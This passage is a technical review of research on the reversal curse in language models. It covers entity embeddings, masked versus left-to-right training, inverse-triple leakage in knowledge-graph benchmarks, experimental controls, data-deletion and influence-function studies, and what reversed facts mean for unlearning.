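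Wang and Sun first removed the problem by giving each entity a single embedding instead of a name made of several tokens. They invented six pairs of inverse relations and trained standard transformers on many facts in both directions, plus some in only one. On the missing directions, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Even a model with one layer did well. The scores are slightly inflated, because Wang and Sun report the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions during a run of three million steps.

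They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained the models on ordinary text. Ten entities shared each token. Accuracy on the reversals dropped to 0.0%, regardless of model depth.

Besides the mismatch between reading and producing, Wang and Sun blame what they call entanglement. Suppose that two people have similar names, and that reading these names activates the neurons of a layer with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the resulting vectors for the two people. If a training step with loss $L$ involves both of them, the first person's vector changes by

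$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta \, (\alpha^\top \beta) \frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term is what the model needs to learn about the first person. The second comes from the other person and is larger the more the two names activate the same neurons. If $\lVert \alpha \rVert^2$ is 1 and the overlap $\alpha^\top \beta$ is 0.3, three tenths of the second person's correction ends up in the first person's vector.

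Changes to the model's design supported both parts of the account. To deal with the mismatch, Wang and Sun had the model predict the internal vector of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. With one layer for recognising names and one for combining them with relations, the mean reciprocal rank rose to 0.86. It fell to 0.23 with three recognition layers and 18 layers on top, as expected if entanglement builds up from layer to layer. Replacing the recognition layers with a memory that gives each name its own slot, so that names no longer overlap, improved the results considerably, but the memory did not help a model that still predicted tokens.

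These designs depend on information that a model of ordinary text would not have. The researchers had to specify where the entities' vectors are, and the memory works only because every name in the data belongs to exactly one entity. Token prediction does sometimes work, however. Some of Kim and colleagues' models learned to reverse facts about family members whose names had several tokens and a shared surname.

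### Why the simple reversals failed

In contrast to these successes, a transformer failed on the simple reversals dataset from *Latent learning*. Lampinen and colleagues gave it 19,800 worked pairs, but it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

The table compares this experiment with the others that reverse the order of the names. Kim et al. and Wang and Sun used an optimiser that shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so the table gives that product at the highest learning rate.

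| Training data | Examples in both directions, per relation | Tokens per name | Shrinkage per step | Result on missing reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families of ten | About 3,000 | Several | 0.03% or more | Near-perfect in some runs |
| Random pairs, one embedding per entity | At least 1,250 | One | 0.0025% | Mean reciprocal rank 0.81–0.98 |
| Random pairs, names of two tokens | At least 25,000 | Two | 0.0025% | 0.0% |
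| Simple reversals | 990 | One | None reported | Near zero |

Model size is unlikely to explain the conflict, since the simple reversals used as many layers as the families of ten, and one layer was enough for random pairs with one embedding each. Name order explains the drop in Zhu and colleagues' study, but it does not explain the differences here, because all four tests reverse the order.

The structure of the data can't be the whole reason either. A family is a closed system in which several facts support the same answer. For instance, if Ebony is Julian's mother and Cody is Ebony's husband, then Cody is probably Julian's father. Simple reversals lack such supporting facts. Random pairs lack them too, yet models learned to reverse those pairs when each entity had its own embedding.

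The entities in the simple reversals are single tokens, so overlapping names are not the cause. But the model may have used different vectors to read an entity and to produce it. Wang and Sun scored each answer against the entities' own embeddings, which probably made the two vectors the same. Without this scoring method, strong weight decay may be necessary, as it was for the families of ten. Weight decay penalises a model for storing two versions of something when one is enough, much as the preference for a small nuclear norm does in the one-layer theory. The results for two-token names also fit this explanation, since Wang and Sun trained on them with less than a tenth of the weight decay that worked for the families.

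The number of examples could also matter. The simple reversals have the fewest examples per relation. In Zhu and colleagues' study, where each family illustrates one of three inverse pairs, the jump came between roughly 1,700 and 3,300 examples per pair. But that threshold is for inverting statements in the prompt, and a model may need more or fewer examples to invert facts in its weights. Repeating the simple reversals with a range of weight decays, and again with ten times as many entities, would separate the two explanations.

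### One stored fact or two

A different training objective solves the simple reversals without any extra facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two ways of training with blanked-out words. One uses a model in the style of BERT, which sees the whole sentence at once and fills in the blanks. The other keeps left-to-right training but puts a copy with blanks before each sentence. For the simple reversals, they trained both kinds of model from scratch. For the other two datasets, they finetuned BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and Gemma-3 4B. These are the accuracies on the missing reversals:

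| Dataset | Fills in blanks | Left-to-right with blanks | Source entity never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that a model that never has to fill in the source, which is A in "A is fiercer than B", can't produce it in the test, as also happened with the celebrities. The forward direction failed in the same way when the researchers blanked out only A and the relation. The fill-in model had seen B in every sentence but could not produce it after "A is fiercer than".

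If a model has to practise each direction separately, it may also store them separately. Jeon and colleagues worked out how this could happen for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order. In a one-layer model, a word $B$ at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j} \, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of the answer $A$ at a blank in position $i$. The entry $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, wherever the two words stand. Only the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on their positions. Filling the blank in "___ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, which then also helps with "B is ___".

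The model shares what it learns between two word orders, but it stores getting from A to B and getting from B to A as separate entries. Filling the blank in "A is ___" raises $Y_{B,A}$, not $Y_{A,B}$. The theory therefore agrees with the last column of the table, because $Y_{A,B}$ never grows if A is never the answer.

This mechanism doesn't require the model to understand the relation. Jeon and colleagues tested it on pairs of letters with no relation words. On sequences of ten symbols, a one-layer masked model got 43% of the reversed questions right, and a left-to-right model got 0%. Changing how the masked model encodes position raised its accuracy to 99.8%. These results show an association that works in both word orders, but the researchers note that their theory does not establish that a model derives the meaning of the inverse relation.

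The mechanism seems to matter in large models too. Jeon and colleagues finetuned several such models on parent–child pairs in one direction only. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, got 44–48% of the reversals right. Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent left-to-right model, learned the trained direction almost perfectly but got only 1–3% of the reversals right.

Coda-Forno and colleagues checked whether their own models had merely associated the two names. If so, B should bring up A even in a sentence with the wrong relation, such as "B is fiercer than ___", but it never did. For the nonsense comparisons, this is good evidence that the link depends on the relation. The evidence is weaker for the simple reversals, where every entity has a trained target for every relation. There, "B is fiercer than" already has a well-learned answer, which would mask an association with A.

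In the same models, the internal vectors of a fact and its reverse are far apart, which suggests that the two are stored separately. To test whether a model might still have a standard way of getting from one to the other, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector of the reverse from the vector of the fact and trained a linear classifier to tell such differences from those between two different facts. For the left-to-right model with blanks, the classifier did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. For the fill-in model, it mainly failed when the two facts had the same source. The researchers conclude that the two directions are probably separate entries, but allow that a nonlinear connection might exist.

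The classifier could also miss some simple connections. It looks for a characteristic difference between a fact and its reverse, which assumes that inverting a fact adds roughly the same vector each time. In the families of ten, adding a fixed vector explained only the husband-wife relation, although the successful models could invert the other relations too. A classifier of this kind might have found nothing in those models either.

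Changing a fact is a more direct test. If a model stores the two directions separately, changing one should leave the other unchanged. Kim and colleagues changed who a woman in one of the families in their data was married to by finetuning a single layer on one new sentence, and repeated this for 50 women per model. Nearly all the edits succeeded, both in models that could reverse facts and in models that couldn't. In the models that could, the related answers usually changed too, so the model named the woman as her new husband's wife and him as her children's father, but in the others these answers almost never changed.

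Across all the models, the strength of the bilinear pattern predicted how well an edit would spread ($R^2 = 0.94$). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models fell largely into two groups, and any two properties that differ between the groups would correlate strongly. The edits themselves are stronger evidence, because a model that stored each direction separately would have kept naming the old wife.

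## How to test whether an answer was inferred or associated

Kim and colleagues' edits show whether a model connects a fact to its reverse, but most benchmarks report only accuracy. The meaning of an accuracy score depends on what else is in the training data. Knowledge-graph researchers encountered this problem years before anyone named the reversal curse.

### Leaked inverses in knowledge graphs

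A knowledge graph is a database of triples, such as (*A Room With A View*, directed by, James Ivory). Large graphs are never complete, so researchers build systems that predict the missing triples. In a typical test, the system receives two parts of a triple and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for the third.

Two datasets, FB15k and WN18, dominated this work for years. FB15k comes from Freebase, a general database, and WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English words. Freebase stores many facts twice, once in each direction. The random split of FB15k's triples often put a film's "directed by" triple in the test set and the matching triple from the director to the film in the training set.

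Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, found that for 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94.0% of WN18's, some training triple already linked the same two entities directly, in either direction. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, counted only true reverses of training triples and found 70.3% and 93%.

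A trivial program can search the training set for pairs of relations that are nearly always inverses of each other, then answer each test question by looking up the reverse triple. Akrami and colleagues' version put the right answer first 71.6% of the time on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18. The best learned systems scored 73.8% and 94.6%.

Toutanova and Chen built a cleaner dataset, FB15k-237, by keeping only one relation from each inverse or near-duplicate pair. They also dropped every test triple whose entities had a direct link in training. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, made a similar version of WN18 called WN18RR. They compared their own version of the inverse rule with learned systems, including their neural network ConvE, by mean reciprocal rank:

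| System | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse rule | 0.660 | 0.010 | 0.963 | 0.35 |
| ConvE | 0.657 | 0.325 | 0.943 | 0.43 |
| ComplEx | 0.692 | 0.247 | 0.941 | 0.44 |

The inverse rule still gets 0.35 on WN18RR because some symmetric relations, such as "similar to", survived the cleaning.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. FB15k-237 has 272,115 training triples, against 483,142 in FB15k, so the systems also had less to learn from. And *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that 212 entities in WN18RR's test set never appear in training, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts impossible to predict sensibly. But the cleaning also changed which systems looked good, because the old ranking had partly measured how well each system learned inverses. Akrami and colleagues report that ComplEx put the right answer in its top ten far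 more often than the older TransE on FB15k (83.2% against 62.4%), but less often on FB15k-237 (42.3% against 47.5%).

Other shortcuts remained. Every team in a sports league has the same set of positions, so a system can predict by association that a team has a quarterback, just because similar teams do. Akrami and colleagues found 142 relations of roughly this kind in FB15k, a dataset that contains no sentences. ConvE scored 0.881 on those in the test set and 0.444 on relations in which the researchers could identify no redundancy.

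Whether a dataset leaks depends on what it is used to test. For knowledge graphs, the inverse rule was a shortcut, because nobody needs to predict a triple whose reverse is already in the database. Researchers studying language models are looking for the ability to apply that rule, so a model that got 96% of its reversals right by inverting forward facts would have overcome the reversal curse. The shortcuts to worry about in that case are all the other ways of reaching the answer.

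(Many knowledge-graph systems also avoid the mismatch between reading a name and producing it, because they use one vector for an entity whether it comes first or second in a triple.)

### Controls for the training data

Five changes to a test or its training data can help to separate the two routes. The table shows what each should do to reversals if a model relies entirely on one route:

| Control | Model that only inverts | Model that only associates |
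|---|---|---|
| Keep only questions with no other deductive path | No change | Little change |
| Delete the supporting facts | No change | Falls to chance |
| Delete the forward fact | Falls to chance | Little change |
| Shuffle properties among entities | No change | Falls to chance |
| Use exceptions that resemble the wrong category | Right | Wrong |

Listing the paths to an answer takes less compute than the other controls because it needs no training. One writes the training facts as triples, applies every valid rule (inversion, chains, inheritance) until no new facts follow, and records each way of deriving the answer. If inversion is the only way, the reversal is strict. Toutanova and Chen's removal of directly linked pairs is a simple version of this control, limited to one-step paths.

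A thorough list would also include rules that are only likely to hold, such as that people have the same citizenship as their parents. Akrami and colleagues tested AMIE, a program that searches a knowledge graph for such rules. It scored 0.308 on FB15k-237, close to the 0.325 that Dettmers and colleagues report for ConvE. Removing the inverses had therefore left many regularities that can produce a good guess without implying the answer. Even a long list of rules can miss a diffuse resemblance, and it can't cover facts that a model learned in pretraining.

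Deleting the supporting facts tests for resemblance directly, but it also means the model trains on the word "eagles" less often, which is the same problem as in the category holdouts. One remedy is to replace each deleted sentence with one about a property that only eagles have. The word then appears just as often in training, but the new sentences don't make eagles resemble robins.

Another way to avoid the problem is to shuffle properties among the animals at random, keeping the number of properties per animal and animals per property the same. Eagles might end up with fur and gills. Training still includes "birds include eagles", so a model that inverts this fact should be unaffected, but resemblance no longer favours the right category. General statements such as "birds have wings" must be removed or shuffled too, since they would now be false. Some animals will still resemble their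 own category by chance, so the experiment is worth repeating with several shuffles.

Before comparing reversals, one should check that the model recalls its forward facts equally well in both versions. The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests that recall might differ, because a network learns properties faster when they occur in consistent groups. The check also matters for deletion.

Exceptions are the only control in the table for which the two routes give opposite answers, as with a bat that resembles birds more than mammals. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model can't invert. Suppose inverting the forward fact adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the right category, and each misleading property subtracts 0.5. With $k$ misleading properties, the log-odds are

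$$1.5 - 0.5\,k.$$

This model is right about animals with one or two misleading properties, undecided at three, and wrong at four or more. If every exception in the test had five, the model would look purely associative. A better test varies the number of misleading properties, $k$, to find where the answers change. A model that only inverts would never switch, and one that only associates would be wrong from the first misleading property.

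Lampinen and colleagues took the distractors from the same branch. This is easier than changing the training data, but it can't replace these controls because it also makes the questions harder.

### A two-by-two design

Deleting the two kinds of fact separately and together gives four training sets. Suppose that each question has 20 options, so that guessing scores 5%. Here are reversal scores for three invented models:

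| Training includes | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and supporting facts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Supporting facts only | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| Forward facts only | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Most of Model A's 60% score comes from something other than reversal. The supporting facts add 50 points, while the forward facts add 5, with or without the supporting facts. An ordinary benchmark would report only the overall score.

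Model B shows why deleting the forward facts is not enough. It can invert them, since it scores 55% from the forward facts alone. Yet its score also falls only from 60% to 55% when they are deleted, which could suggest that it hardly uses them. The drop is small because the model has two routes that lead to mostly the same answers, so losing either one lowers the score only slightly.

Model C needs both kinds of fact. Each adds only 5 points alone, but together they add 55, which leaves 45 points that come from the combination:

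$$60 - 10 - 10 + 5 = 45.$$

One explanation is that the model applies the rule, but only after it has learned the names properly from the supporting facts. Another is that the two kinds of fact together create an association. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer theory, for example, the link from Bob to Alice forms only if training includes both the forward fact and the identity statements.

Another training set could distinguish between these explanations. It would keep the supporting facts but replace "birds include eagles" with "birds avoid eagles", which has the same names in the same order. If the model still answers 60% of the questions correctly, it was not using the meaning of "include". If the score falls to 10%, the model was using the relation.

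The test needs to be fairly large. With 200 questions in each condition, the difference between 60% and 55% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be noise. About 800 questions per condition would halve that to 2.5 points. Each condition also needs several training runs, because changing only the random seed determined whether some of Kim and colleagues' models could reverse facts.

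### Deletions that researchers have carried out

No published study appears to have used this design to test reversals, though studies of other questions have used parts of it. Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of their nonsense taxonomy, and category holdouts remove most facts about one category. In the closest large-scale experiments, researchers deleted text about real facts and then tested those facts in the ordinary direction.

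*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general method for such experiments. The researcher starts with a model whose developers saved copies at many points during pretraining, and picks facts that one of these copies gets right. The researcher finds the documents that mention both entities in a fact, among those the model was trained on between the previous copy and this one, and alters them so that the two entities no longer appear together. The researcher then goes back to the previous copy and repeats that stretch of training with the altered documents.

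This takes much less compute than training a new model, but the model may already have learned the fact from documents earlier in training. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that neither co-occurrence nor document search fully explains what their models have learned.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, including one on English Wikipedia. They tested the Wikipedia model on 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training text. The questions were multiple-choice, with about 32 options on average, and a fact counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in three different wordings. The model met this standard for 20.5% of the facts.

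The researchers then deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in a fact the model had learned. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it without the other. A new model trained on the remaining text still scored 17.3%.

The overall drop was small because gains offset many of the losses. The new model lost 261 facts, about 40% of those the first model got right, and gained roughly 160 others. Some gains came from removing sentences that had favoured a wrong answer. Without the sentences about Warsaw, the model was less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it could choose Prague instead.

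About 60% of the learned facts remained after the researchers deleted the sentences expected to convey them. Sindlinger and colleagues mention earlier work by Christoph and colleagues, who attribute similar cases to transfer from related facts and to the model's tendency to favour likely answers. For example, a model could guess from a Polish-looking surname that somebody was born in Warsaw. Some of the 60% may instead be due to the filter missing unusual forms of a name, or to chance, since the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

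The same method had a much larger effect on a rule of grammar. English allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". Deleting sentences that used words like "anymore" correctly lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The small effect on facts is therefore not due to a general weakness of deletion.

### Influence functions

Retraining a large model once for every document is out of the question. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. They approximate how much some quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer, would change if training included one more copy of a document $z$:

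$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N} \, \nabla f^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z).$$

$N$ is the number of training documents. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the model's loss on the document depends on each weight, and $\nabla f$ does the same for the answer. The influence is positive if the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the weights.

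Suppose a model has only one weight, with $\nabla L(z) = -2$, $\nabla f = 3$ and $H = 4$. Then $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 1.5$, so with 1,000 documents, an extra copy of $z$ would raise the log-probability of the answer by about 0.0015.

A large model has billions of parameters, so $H$ is too big to compute exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their test sentences was "The first President of the United States was George Washington." The training passages with the most influence on "George Washington" all mentioned the presidency before the name.

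To test whether order mattered, the researchers wrote passages about an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last, but a much weaker one when it came first. Removing the part about the presidency did not change this remaining influence, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the relation.

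A similar comparison would be useful for the eagle question. Without this comparison, the remaining influence of the reversed sentence might have looked like weak evidence of inversion.

The same pattern appeared in translation from English to Mandarin. A passage that gave English sentences followed by their translations had an influence of 0.116 on another such translation. When the translations came first, the influence was 0.030, only slightly more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Berglund and colleagues see these results as complementary evidence for the reversal curse, obtained without finetuning on invented facts.

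Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change near the model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues warn that models might learn to generalise across word orders in ways that these estimates miss. Near-perfect reversal in the families of ten may be an example, since it depended on how the whole network had organised its knowledge, and one extra document would barely change that organisation.

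Later work makes influence harder to interpret for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, among the ten most influential sentences for facts that the Wikipedia model lost after the deletion, only 19% contained both entities and 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to a scaling step that gives very short texts too much weight. They also cite earlier studies of larger models, in which ordinary word search was better than influence at finding the documents that state a fact.

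A list full of separate mentions of Paris and France is correct if the model relies on those mentions, but misleading if it learned the fact from sentences that state it. The deletion doesn't show which is true, because it also removed many of the separate mentions.

Comparing two answers makes the lists more informative. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one, which cancels any effect common to both. For eagles, one could compare "eagles are a type of bird" with "eagles are a type of fish" and see whether "birds include eagles" or the sentences about wings and feathers contribute more to the difference. Because the influence scores are only estimates, it would make sense to check them by deleting the most influential facts and retraining.

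### Facts that come back after unlearning

The same difficulty arises when a developer wants a model to forget something. Unlearning methods try to remove chosen facts, such as private information, from a trained model without training a new one. If the model can still answer a question about a removed fact, the method may have failed, or it may have worked and the model is rebuilding the answer from related facts.

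In one of the families Kim and colleagues invented, Julian's father is Cody. Suppose a developer removes this fact from a model. The model may still contain the reversed statement, that Cody's son is Julian. It may also contain a pair of facts that imply the removed one, such as that Ebony is Julian's mother and Cody is her husband, or that Jamie is Julian's sister and Cody is her father. To prevent the model from recovering the fact in any of these ways, the developer has to remove the reversed statement and at least one fact from each pair, which means losing facts about Ebony and Jamie that nobody asked to remove.

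Listing paths can at least identify these deductions. An answer reached by association has no such list of paths, because every property that eagles share with robins makes "bird" a little more likely, and none is essential.

The usual ideal for unlearning is a model retrained without the unwanted text. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, such a model still answered about 60% of the targeted questions correctly, which suggests that retraining can achieve little for ordinary facts. An unlearning method that leaves the same number of right answers may have removed everything the deleted sentences taught, so judging it requires comparing its score with the retrained model's, not just with zero.

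A wrong answer can also mislead when testing whether a model has unlearned a fact. Removing "Julian's father is Cody" may leave "Cody's son is Julian" intact, much as Kim and colleagues' edits rarely spread in the models that could not reverse facts. The test should therefore include both "Who is Julian's father?" and "Who is Cody's son?"
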